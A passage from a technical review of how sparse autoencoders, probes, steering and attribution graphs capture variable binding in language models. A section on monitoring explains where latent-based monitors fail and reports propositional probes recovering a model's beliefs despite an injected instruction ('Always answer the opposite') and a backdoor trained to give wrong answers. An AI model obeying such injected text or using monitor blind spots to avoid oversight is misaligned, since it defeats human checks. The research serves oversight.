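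The order of entities is also hard to divide into latents. Suppose the first, second and third tags are evenly spaced on a straight line. A simple SAE's encoder must then give the second tag the average of the scores it gives the first and third. A latent that is inactive for the first and third tags must also be inactive for the second, so no latent can be active for the second tag alone. In a flat grid of three entities and three relations, only the four corner cells could have latents of their own.

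The problem is less severe if the line or grid is curved, and Feng and Steinhardt's three tags did not lie on a straight line. A TopK SAE could also avoid it, because whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores. But an SAE may well represent the order by how strongly a few latents activate, rather than by which ones are active.

Some of these mechanisms should be easier to detect. Under lexical retrieval, the activation at *tea* should contain information about *Tim*, and the previous-entity slot puts Alice's trait on Bob's tokens. An SAE could learn latents for either, but they would be easy to mislabel. As Bogdan and Lindsey point out, researchers usually label a latent by reading the text around the tokens where it is most active. A latent for "the previous character is tall" is active on Bob's tokens, where the text says that Bob is cool.

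## What do sparse autoencoders recover when a binding is present?

It is easiest to check what SAEs recover from activations whose bindings we already know. Zhang and McCoy trained SAEs on activations from the sentences they had used to fit tensor products, such as "the linguist will see the student". The 77 nouns and five verbs give 29,645 sentences but only 77 + 5 + 77 = 159 word-role pairs, few enough for an SAE to have a separate latent for each pair.

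For each of six models, they compared three SAEs.

- The top-k SAE learned without labels, in the usual way.
- The supervised SAE had exactly 159 latents, one for each pair. An extra term in its loss rewarded the encoder for giving its highest scores to the three pairs in the sentence.
- The constructed SAE came from a fitted tensor product, through their formula for pair latents, with no SAE training.

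Zhang and McCoy measured reconstruction by R² and gave each latent a quality score. For a latent that stands for a word-role pair, such as *linguist* as subject, quality is the probability that it is more active on a random sentence with that pair than on a random sentence without it. Ties count as half, so a useless latent scores 50%. The top-k latents had no assigned pairs, so Zhang and McCoy gave each one the pair it matched best on the training sentences, then scored it on new sentences.

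| Model | Top-k R² | Top-k quality (%) | Supervised R² | Supervised quality (%) | Constructed R² | Constructed quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 72.52 | 0.97 | 99.99 | 0.93 | 99.77 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 92.63 | 0.99 | 97.26 | 0.97 | 99.98 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 80.84 | 0.96 | 99.40 | 0.92 | 99.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 94.11 | 1.00 | 99.78 | 0.99 | 94.92 |
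| OLMo2-13B | 0.98 | 93.97 | 0.99 | 99.85 | 0.98 | 99.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 97.94 | 0.99 | 99.45 | 0.98 | 99.92 |

The best supervised and constructed results show that an ordinary SAE encoder can have a good latent for each pair. The top-k results are harder to interpret, because the quality score hardly tests binding. For example, a latent that is active whenever *linguist* appears, in either role, would score 99.35% as a detector of *linguist* as subject, higher than any top-k SAE in the table. Only one in 77 of the sentences without a linguist as subject has a linguist as object, so the latent ties on 1.3% of the comparisons and gets the rest right. It would score 50% on a stricter test that compared sentences with *linguist* as subject against only those with *linguist* as object.

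The average is also taken over latents, not pairs. The top-k SAEs had between 1,024 and 4,096 latents for 159 pairs, so the average can be high even if some pairs have no latent, and the extra latents may lower it. For the three language models, the selected SAEs used 64 or 128 active latents to represent a sentence with three variable words, so the codes were less sparse than the sentences.

High reconstruction scores need similar caution. For the language models, a sum of three fixed contributions, one for each word in its role, explained only 64% to 74% of the variation in the activations. The SAEs constructed from those same fits could explain 98% to 99% because a latent's strength can vary from sentence to sentence, and because nothing in the formula keeps the latents for absent nouns at zero. The extra accuracy is therefore not evidence that *linguist* as subject makes the same contribution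 in every sentence.

### A toy model that looks up facts

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports a less favourable result. Its transformer reads five to eight facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a second entity, then a query with a relation and an entity. It has to output the second entity of the matching fact. The query reverses the order of the fact's first two items, so the model can't succeed just by continuing a sequence it has already seen. After 16 million training examples, it answered every test question correctly.

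*Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up of the same project, describes how the model does this. At the comma after each fact, one first-layer attention head writes an address, the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector. The other writes the payload, the answer to return if the address matches. The two second-layer heads then compare the query with the addresses, and in every test both gave the correct comma their highest score.

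The model also depends on these addresses. When researchers copied the matching address to the comma of a different fact, the model became uncertain between the two answers. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's payload. On average, the correct answer went from scoring 24.46 higher than the other answer to scoring 24.49 lower.

The team then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, of which about eight were active at a time. The SAEs explained 99.9% of the variation at the address head and 99.7% in the residual stream, and the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on the reconstructions. To check what the latents stood for, the team picked the best latent for each target and computed its F1 score, which is

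F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of the latent's activations that fall on the target, and R is recall, the share of the target's occurrences on which the latent is active.

| Where the SAE read | Target | Mean F1 of the best latents |
|---|---|---|
| Address head | Entity | 0.585 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 |
| Residual stream | Payload | 0.958 |
| Residual stream | Entity and relation together | 0.195 |

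A linear probe on the residual stream identified the entity-relation pair with 100% accuracy. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* presents the encoding of this pair as an example of a representation that a probe can decode and the model uses, but that an SAE doesn't cleanly expose.

The figure of 0.195 is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an SAE that had recovered an additive address code exactly would have scored slightly lower. The ideal dictionary for such a code has latents for entities and relations but none for their combinations. The 1,000 entity-relation pairs and 100 possible payloads suggest 100 entities and ten relations, so the latent for an entity would be active on all ten of its addresses. As a detector of one address, it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/10, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

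The scores for the separate factors are better evidence of a problem, because a perfect dictionary would score 1 on both. A lack of space can't explain the lower scores. If each head outputs 128 numbers, as is usual for a model of this width, there is room for 110 linearly independent directions, and a linear encoder could separate all the entities and relations exactly.

An average F1 of 0.585 doesn't distinguish between two possibilities. A latent might be active on every occurrence of an entity but have a precision of only 41%, because it is also active on other entities. Or it might be active only on that entity but have a recall of 41%, because it covers only about four of the entity's ten relations. In the second case, the SAE would have split the entity into latents for particular combinations of entity and relation.

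The choice of score also exaggerates the contrast with Zhang and McCoy's results. Suppose a latent is active on every sentence with *linguist* as subject and on 12% of the others. Its quality score is 94%, about the same as the top-k averages for Qwen3-8B and OLMo2. But if we take one sentence for each of the 77 subjects, it is active on the *linguist* sentence and about nine others, so its precision is 10% and its F1 is 0.18.

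A fairer test for an additive code would let the reader use two latents at once. Each comma stores only one address, so if the entity and relation latents were perfect, a reader could identify the address from the two that were active.

Full-sized language models also show a gap between probes and sparse readings. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used a sparse decomposition in which each direction stands for a word. They found that linear probes could identify an entity's role almost perfectly from the whole activation, but did worse on the sparse part than on a random subspace of the same rank.

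### Order stored in strengths

A low score can also come from how the network encodes information, even if the SAE is well trained and the score is fair. For example, the transformer in *Order by Scale* stored order in relative strengths instead of the slots theorists had predicted.

An SAE can still recover this kind of order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on the same kind of model, whose task was to copy two items in order. In one SAE, a single latent's activation correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004.

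Rescaling that latent made the model swap 49.8% of all its outputs, and 77.8% of those for which the latent was active. Rescaling can't change a latent whose strength is zero, so these figures imply that it was active about 64% of the time. We could therefore learn little about the order from whether the latent was active, but a lot from its value. Latents are usually labelled using the inputs that activate them most strongly, so the label would describe only one end of this latent's scale.

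This result is better for SAEs than the retrieval transformer's scores, because one latent both tracked the order and affected it. But the model was built for a single copying task, and the strongest evidence comes from one latent in one SAE. In a network with many kinds of relation, a single latent for order might also have to encode which two items are in that order.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

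Fixed labels also fit tags badly, because the same tag marks different things in different texts. Some latents in Gemma 2 2B behave this way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are hard to label, and researchers have suspected that SAE training produces them by accident.

Sun and colleagues tested that suspicion by removing the subspace of the dense latents from the model's activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents must reflect something in the activations. They also tend to come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, each pair covering the two halves of one line.

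Some of these pairs, mostly in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text and switch when the topic changes. In one text, a pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues call the members of such a pair context-binding latents and suggest that the pair may work as a register for whichever idea is active.

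They tested this by steering the model towards one latent or the other as it continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs of latents that steered best, the judge answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts. If the latents had a fixed meaning that the judge could recognise, it should have answered "unclear" much less often with examples from other texts.

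Sun and colleagues say that this doesn't prove a binding mechanism, and that the latents might stand for general properties that are hard to describe. The experiment also concerns topics, so it doesn't show that a latent links Bob to Thailand. Researchers could test for such a link by putting two entities and two attributes in a text and checking whether changing the latent at one token makes the model match that token with a different partner.

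If these latents are registers, labelling them from examples across many texts can't work. The label would have to be something like "the first of the two current ideas", and a reader would need the text to find out which idea that is. A low interpretability score for such a latent would result from the way the model encodes ideas.

### Combinations that the network doesn't store

An SAE can also make the opposite error and learn a latent for a combination that has no direction of its own in the network. A penalty on the total strength of the latents encourages this, as the "red square" example showed. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this happens in practice.

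The experiment used a toy network whose activations each consisted of two numbers. Each input contained one feature from a first pair, say *red* or *blue*, and one from a second pair, say *square* or *circle*. The network stored *red* and *blue* in opposite directions, as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and *square* and *circle* as (0, 1) and (0, −1). A red square was therefore a point such as (0.8, 0.3), where 0.8 is the strength of *red* and 0.3 is the strength of *square*.

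The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, with one latent for each of the four combinations. Changing the learning rate or the size of the penalty did not reliably fix this, and neither did adding an extra penalty on latents with overlapping directions. The four diagonals are as far apart as the four original directions, so the extra penalty does not favor either set.

Suppose *red* has strength a, *square* has strength b, and the reconstruction must be exact. The total strength of the latents is a + b if they match the original features, and √2 times the larger of a and b if they are the diagonal latents. If a and b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and 0.94, so the total is about 6% lower with the diagonal latents.

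The SAE's latents aren't obviously wrong here. The activations fill a square evenly, and nothing about that square shows that the horizontal and vertical directions are the real features. The experimenters knew this only because they had generated the data. But the "red square" latent would still mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the network stores a binding.

Anders and colleagues then made the task easier for the SAEs by having 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. When *red* appears alone with strength a, the penalty is a with the original directions and √2a with the diagonals, which need two latents to reconstruct it. Averaged over all the inputs, the penalty is 0.63 for the original features and 0.77 for the combinations. By the same calculation, the original features have the lower penalty once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. Yet some SAEs still learned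 combinations. In those runs, the optimisation failed to find the original features even though they had the lower penalty, so a better objective would not have been enough.

This problem may be smaller in realistic settings. Two sets of n features contain 2n features in total but allow n² combinations. There are four of each when n is 2, but 20 features and 100 combinations when n is 10. As n grows, each combination becomes rare, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the original features. They leave open what happens when two features from different sets nearly always occur together.

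The retrieval transformer's SAE limited the number of active latents instead of penalizing their strength. An address needs only two active latents, but the training did not reward using two rather than eight. The SAE also had 1,024 latents, enough for each of the 1,000 entity-relation combinations to have its own. It could have reached almost the same loss with latents for entities and relations, for their combinations, or for a mixture of both. A mixture would produce middling F1 scores like the ones observed.

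### Old concepts in new combinations

A dictionary that works on its training data can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic data, the learned dictionary was the main cause of this failure. A sparse search succeeded with the true dictionary, but with the learned one it did little better than the SAE's own encoder.

The search, called FISTA, starts with every strength at zero, then repeatedly adjusts the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks the small ones to zero. Starting from the encoder's output instead made little difference.

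In a test with 100 concepts, ten of them active in each activation of 47 numbers, the SAEs' latents were less useful than the raw activations for detecting a concept in new combinations, and more data did not help. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and updating the dictionary needed about 1,000 examples to recover the concepts almost perfectly. At 5,000 concepts, however, even its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

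These concepts have no roles, but the result still applies to a dictionary of pair features if we treat *cats*-as-subject and *owls*-as-object as two concepts. An SAE trained on many examples of each, but none of both together, could then fail to decode "cats chase owls" even with the right number of latents. This would be a failure of systematicity, the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised, but in the SAE and not necessarily in the network it is applied to.

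Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks with activations from Gemma 2 2B. The classical method averaged 95.8%, a probe on the raw activations 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. These differences are small, and the tasks don't test new combinations. No public benchmark for natural text withholds known combinations of concepts, so nobody has directly measured how badly SAEs fail on new combinations in a real language model.

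### Adding products to the decoder

If networks combine features by multiplication, an obvious repair is to let the SAE multiply as well. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder but gave the decoder extra terms:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z is the list of latent strengths, and Az is the ordinary sum of directions. For every pair of latents, B has a direction that the decoder multiplies by the product of their strengths, and Γ does the same for triples. λ₂ and λ₃ scale the pair and triple terms, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

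In the PolySAE paper's example, an ordinary SAE could represent "Starbucks" with latents for *star* and *coffee*, but it would then represent a star mentioned near coffee the same way. It could instead use a separate latent for Starbucks, but that latent would have no connection to the other two. PolySAE can add a direction that appears only when the *star* and *coffee* latents are both active.

With 16,384 latents and activations of 768 numbers, B would have about 206 billion entries if written out in full. PolySAE instead builds the pair term from a few shared directions, typically 64, in three steps.

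1. Multiply z by a matrix U to get 64 numbers, where the number sᵣ is Σ zᵢUᵢᵣ.
2. Square each of these numbers.
3. Multiply each square by a learned direction cᵣ, and add up the results.

If only latents i and j are active, then

sᵣ² = zᵢ²Uᵢᵣ² + 2zᵢzⱼUᵢᵣUⱼᵣ + zⱼ²Uⱼᵣ²

The middle term is the interaction. Each latent has only its own row of U, and the direction for any pair is computed from the two latents' rows. The triple term uses cubes instead of squares. The ordinary term also uses U, whose columns are perpendicular. For GPT-2 small, all this adds less than 3% to the number of parameters.

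Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models with three sparsity rules. They measured how well the single best latent classified texts, for example by language, topic or sentiment. The average F1 was about eight points higher than with ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction error was about the same. The gain was smallest on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, at 0.7 to 4.7 points depending on the rule. With five latents instead of one, PolySAE scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was TopK on Gemma, where the ordinary SAE scored about 85 and PolySAE about 78.

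They also checked whether the interaction terms just record which latents are often active together. Interaction strength had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two latents co-occurred, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. A language model rated 70,000 of the stronger interactions for how well they matched a combination of the two latents' meanings, and 12% scored above 0.9, which leaves most without a clear reading. In a steering test, PolySAE's directions promoted the right word more than an ordinary SAE's did for 21 of 27 compound concepts. But the researchers steered with the sum of the two latents' ordinary directions, so this didn't test the product term.

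None of these tests involves roles, and PolySAE doesn't solve the problem of who chases whom. The interaction between *cats* and *dogs* depends on the product of their rows in U, which is the same in either order. If "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" activate the same latents at the same strengths, PolySAE reconstructs them as the same vector, as any decoder would. Adding latents for *subject* and *object* wouldn't help, because both would be active in both sentences. The decoder multiplies every active pair, so it would combine *cats* with both *subject* and *object* each time.

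PolySAE could be more useful where an activation holds a single binding. If the activation is one filler multiplied by one role, a dictionary could have separate latents for fillers and roles and let the decoder combine them. For 10,000 fillers and 50 roles, it would need 10,050 latents instead of one for each of the 500,000 pairs. But PolySAE's 64 shared directions might be too few, because all its pair directions would lie within 64 dimensions, while a tensor product of 64-dimensional fillers and eight-dimensional roles can fill 512.

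Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only models of up to two billion parameters and SAEs that fix the number of active latents. A direct test of binding would be to train PolySAE on Zhang and McCoy's sentences and check whether it distinguishes "the linguist will see the student" from "the student will see the linguist".

### Code, training or score

Lamsiyah and colleagues list four things that can stop an SAE from recovering a feature: how the network represents it, the rule that sets how many latents are active, the training data and the encoder. For bindings, we should add the choice of score, because a score that makes sense for one way of encoding a binding can be meaningless for another. Three comparisons can help separate these causes.

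The cheapest is to work out, before training anything, how a perfect dictionary and one with no information about roles would score.

Researchers can test whether the code is responsible by building latents by hand from measured directions. If the hand-built latents can't show the binding either, as would happen with tags that are new in every text, no amount of SAE training will help. On ModernBERT's sentence vectors, however, the hand-built latents scored far better than the top-k ones. ModernBERT's code therefore allows good pair latents, and the top-k result must come from the training or from the many spare latents included in the average.

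If the code allows good latents but training doesn't find them, the next step is to compare the training loss of the hand-built dictionary with that of the trained one. If the hand-built dictionary has the lower loss, the optimisation failed to reach the better solution, as apparently happened to Anders and colleagues when most of their inputs had a single feature. If the trained dictionary has the lower loss, the objective itself favours the wrong latents.

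The results for the three embedding models suggest the second problem. For each model, the top-k SAE reconstructed the activations best but had the lowest quality, while the constructed SAE reconstructed them worst but had a quality above 99%. Choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction alone would therefore have meant picking the one whose latents matched the word-role pairs least well. The comparison is not exact, because the top-k SAEs had 1,024 latents and the others had 159.

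## What goes wrong in monitoring and steering when bindings are missed?

An SAE whose latents don't separate roles can still show which concepts are present, and a monitor might rely on this. Suppose a language model manages a company's shared files, and a monitor reports active latents for *Alice*, *Bob*, *Carol*, *instruct*, *delete* and *files*. The text might be "Alice instructs Bob to delete Carol's files", but the same latents would be active for all six ways of assigning the three people to the roles of instructor, deleter and owner.

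If only Alice may order deletions, two of the six arrangements are allowed and four are not, but the monitor has to treat all six alike. Suppose Bob or Carol gives the order in ten of 10,000 such messages. Flagging every message catches all ten but raises 9,990 false alarms. Flagging no messages is correct for 99.9% of them but misses all ten.

A monitor could enforce this rule knowing only the instructor's name, and knowing who fills one more role would settle all three. Depending on how the model encodes bindings, the monitor could get the names from latents for specific roles, from the latents' strengths or from matching tags. The order of the names isn't enough, because "Carol's files are the ones Alice instructs Bob to delete" puts the owner first.

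A second language model could read the message directly. Reading the first model's activations is more useful when we want to know how it interpreted the message, especially if its answers might not reflect that interpretation.

### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduces a tool that produces a list of propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. The input texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food.

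1. Find the concepts. There is one linear probe each for names, countries, jobs and foods. The vector for *Italy* is the average activation for Italy minus the average over all countries. At each token, the country probe picks the country whose vector has the highest inner product with the activation, or none if every score is below a threshold.
2. Compute a similarity score between each attribute's activation and each name's activation.
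3. Give each attribute to the name with the highest score.
4. Write the proposition. The kind of attribute determines the relation, so a country always means LivesIn.

The score in step 2 has to compare the binding IDs, or tags, and ignore everything else in the activations. A researcher could learn the relevant directions from labelled pairs, but they would cover only the tags in those texts. Feng and colleagues instead found them by measuring what changes the model's answers. They took a text with two people and two countries, and moved both people's tags to their midpoint and both countries' tags to theirs. The model could then only guess who lived where. Next they considered adding a small vector x to the first person's activation and subtracting it from the second's, and doing the same to the countries with a vector y. The average probability of the right answers is then roughly

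F(x, y) = 0.5 + xᵀHy

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, one with respect to x and one with respect to y.

For example, suppose activations had two numbers and H were [[0.2, 0], [0, 0]]. If x and y are both (1, 0), F is 0.7. If y is (−1, 0) instead, F is 0.3, because the model now tends to pair each person with the wrong country. If x is (0, 1), F stays at 0.5 whatever y is, so the second number plays no part in binding. In Tulu, H has 5,120 rows and columns. A singular value decomposition ranks directions by how strongly they affect binding, and Feng and colleagues kept the top 50. The similarity score for activations z and z′ is

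d(z, z′) = zᵀU S² Uᵀz′

where U contains the 50 directions and S their strengths. The concept probes are linear, but this score multiplies one activation by another.

In a test of the 50 dimensions, swapping the parts of two people's activations that lie in them also swapped the people's countries in the model's answers. This worked even with three people, although H came from texts about two.

### When the model's answers are wrong

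Feng and colleagues compared the probes with the model's answers to questions about the text. An exact match requires all six correct propositions and no extras. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct propositions by the number that appear in either the predicted list or the true one.

| Text | Exact match, answers | Exact match, probes | Jaccard, answers | Jaccard, probes |
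|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, injected instruction | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, injected instruction | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, injected instruction | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Stories in Spanish, backdoored model | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

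Injecting the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text ruined the model's answers but barely affected the probes. For the backdoor, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The probes still recovered most of the propositions, but they got the whole list right only 9% of the time.

We can work out how much of this success depends on binding. A tool that found every concept but gave every attribute to the same person would get three of the six propositions right. Its list and the correct list would contain nine different propositions between them, so the Jaccard index would be 3/9, or 0.33. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the score on simple sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.33.

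On the stories, however, much of the error came from failing to find the concepts. The four concept probes found all the right values in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the stories. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed on about 68% of the stories, so even perfect pairing could not have raised the exact-match score much above 68%.

A third test used texts that stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype. The probes had the same bias, but much less of it. Feng and colleagues infer that stereotypes affect both how the model binds gender to job and how it answers. The probes therefore match the text more closely than the answers do, but they can still reflect the model's misreadings.

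The method also has limits that matter for the deletion example. With three people, the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The score is also symmetric and indicates only that two tokens belong together. In "Alice instructs Bob", both people belong with *instruct*, so a high score for each wouldn't show who gave the order. Feng and colleagues say future versions would need role-filler binding.

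So far, researchers have discussed *propositional probes* more than they have used them as monitors. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers them as a step towards "thought logging", a running record of what an AI system represents as true. Older methods needed a probe for each proposition, but propositional probes combine concepts, so 50 name vectors and 50 country vectors can cover 2,500 propositions, including ones nobody anticipated. Someone still has to choose the names, countries and relations.

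### The direction that predicts and the direction that controls

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. A direction for a concept alone can't target one binding, so turning down *delete* wherever it is active would weaken it in messages about Alice as much as in messages about Bob.

Echo features, which give one concept a separate direction for each role, create another problem. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate it with a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to the current one:

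t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

If *toxic* is represented by the direction v, a toxic word adds v to its own activation and Av to the next word's. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless function word. Any sign of toxicity there comes from the previous word, so the probe learns Av. It may predict toxic continuations very well, and the researcher may try to prevent them by subtracting Av from every activation.

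Whether this works depends on how later layers use the two directions. Suppose the tendency to continue with a toxic word is 0.9 times the strength of v plus 0.2 times the strength of Av. If the current and previous words are both toxic, so that both strengths are 1, the total is 1.1. Removing Av lowers it only to 0.9, while removing v lowers it to 0.2. Wattenberg and Viégas expect the best intervention to subtract c₁v + c₂Av, with different values for c₁ and c₂. Finding those values requires steering experiments, because a probe's accuracy doesn't show how later layers weight the directions.

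Several earlier studies had found that the best vectors for predicting a behaviour were different from the best vectors for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this mismatch a predict/control discrepancy and say their explanation for it is speculative.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could read the digits that models carry from one column to the next in arithmetic, with stable accuracy across layers and tokens. However, steering along the probes' directions failed to change the carries correctly. Echoes could produce this result, but so could a copy of the carry that the models don't use. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for a second direction for the same carry and steer with different mixtures of the two.

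### Do latents keep their meaning in combination?

If latents behaved like a bag of features, adding a compatible concept would activate more latents and leave the old ones active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for *shovel* should stay active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this by comparing the latents active at the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel".

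Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, and the share rose with the number of adjectives, up to five. The trends were similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In a toy model built from known features, by contrast, a large enough SAE came close to the expected union of latents.

In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation. Around 80% of these had scores close to zero at the noun where they disappeared, so most had faded rather than been strongly suppressed. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference between overlapping directions explains the whole loss. Absorption doesn't seem to explain it all either, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption had similar losses. Some of the change may be unrelated to meaning, since adding an adjective also moves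 the noun to a later position.

This instability makes it risky to infer a binding by comparing sets of latents. If the set changes when *cats* moves from subject to object, the change may be due to the new role or to the nearby words.

### Do their effects add up?

Even a stable set of latents might have effects that depend on one another. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this dependence in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents at one token position and recorded the effect on the output. They then fitted a model that adds up a fixed effect for each latent, and calculated the share of the variation in the output that the model left unexplained.

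An example with two latents shows what the measure captures. If the output is 0 with neither latent present, 1 with just one and 2 with both, an additive model fits exactly. If the output is 1 only when both are present and 0 otherwise, the best additive model leaves one third of the variation unexplained. If the output is 1 when both or neither are present and 0 otherwise, an additive model explains none of the variation.

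When a model binds by matching tags, two exchanges that each change its output can cancel each other when made together. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, exchanging the countries' tags cancelled the effect of exchanging the people's tags. Adding the effects of the separate exchanges would therefore predict the combined result very badly.

At the main layers that Ma and colleagues studied, the unexplained share was much smaller, with medians from 1.5% to 8.2% across three models and six tasks. Adding a term for each pair of latents still improved predictions of how removal sets would rank, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. SAE latents also left less unexplained than random mixtures of the same 16 contributions in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the latents left about 2% unexplained and the mixtures 12%. So the SAEs found directions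 whose effects are unusually close to additive.

Earlier layers were less additive. In a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something, as in "John gave a drink to", the unexplained share was 13% to 23% at the earliest layers tested and 1.5% to 18% at the latest. We would expect this if the model determines each person's role over successive layers. But random mixtures also generally became more additive in later layers, probably because less computation remained.

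Steering was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B, one in each of 16 layers, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. One possible reason is that steering an early layer changes the activations that later steering acts on. Testing steering directions one at a time may therefore give a poor idea of their combined effect.

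The experiments that removed latents changed one token position at a time, but retrieving a bound attribute can depend on a match between two positions. Their low figures therefore don't show that binding is additive.

### Attribution graphs leave out the lookup

An attribution graph maps how a model reached an answer on one prompt. Its nodes are active features at particular layers and tokens, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. The features usually come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt so that the contributions can be summed.

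Fixing the attention weights removes the multiplication that looks up a binding. In the earlier example, a question about Bob directed almost all the attention to *Thailand*. The graph then has a strong edge from *Thailand* to the answer, but none showing that Bob's tag directed attention there. If we swapped the countries' tags, the fixed weights would still select *Thailand*, whereas the real model would switch to *France*.

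Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call missing information of this kind the crux of the computation on many prompts. Their solution uses SAEs to split up attention scores. If the SAEs decompose the activation at the query into Σ aᵢvᵢ and the one at the key into Σ bⱼvⱼ, the score is

Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (vᵢᵀMvⱼ), plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors

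where M combines the head's query and key matrices, as before. Each term gives the contribution of one feature at the query paired with one at the key. In the example, if the SAE has latents for the tags, the score for *Thailand* is 4, and all of it comes from the second tag at the query meeting the second tag at the key.

Kamath and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The old graph showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier *Sally*. The new method showed why the model attended to that token. Earlier heads had marked *Sally* as the name of an aunt, and later heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names.

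In a multiple-choice question, the heads detected a "correct answer" feature on the text of the options and used it to select the matching letter. The fixed-attention graph had reduced this binding between an answer and its letter to an edge from "B" to "B".

The method explains scores better than it explains attention. A position with a score of 4 gets 98% of the attention if the only other position scores 0, but 50% if the other position also scores 4. Kamath and colleagues have to inspect the other positions by hand to find out why those positions received less attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing many possible key features for each query feature, using only the model's weights. This simulates competition between features, which may differ from the competition on a particular text.

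Another difficulty is that a single score has 2,500 pairs of latents when 50 are active at each position. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that the interactions were quite sparse, and in one example a single pair was much stronger than all the others. Researchers can also train the model to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a model with sparse attention needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. But some work still uses fixed attention, such as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

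### Finding the lookup without latents

If no latent represents a tag, the tag's effect ends up in the error terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working directly with queries and keys. It compares keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't, while holding other factors constant. For each group, it averages the outer products of queries and keys, then subtracts one average from the other.

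With two equally common tags, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] for matching pairs and [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]] for mismatched pairs. The difference is [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], which has a single direction, (1, −1). The head needs only that direction to tell the tags apart.

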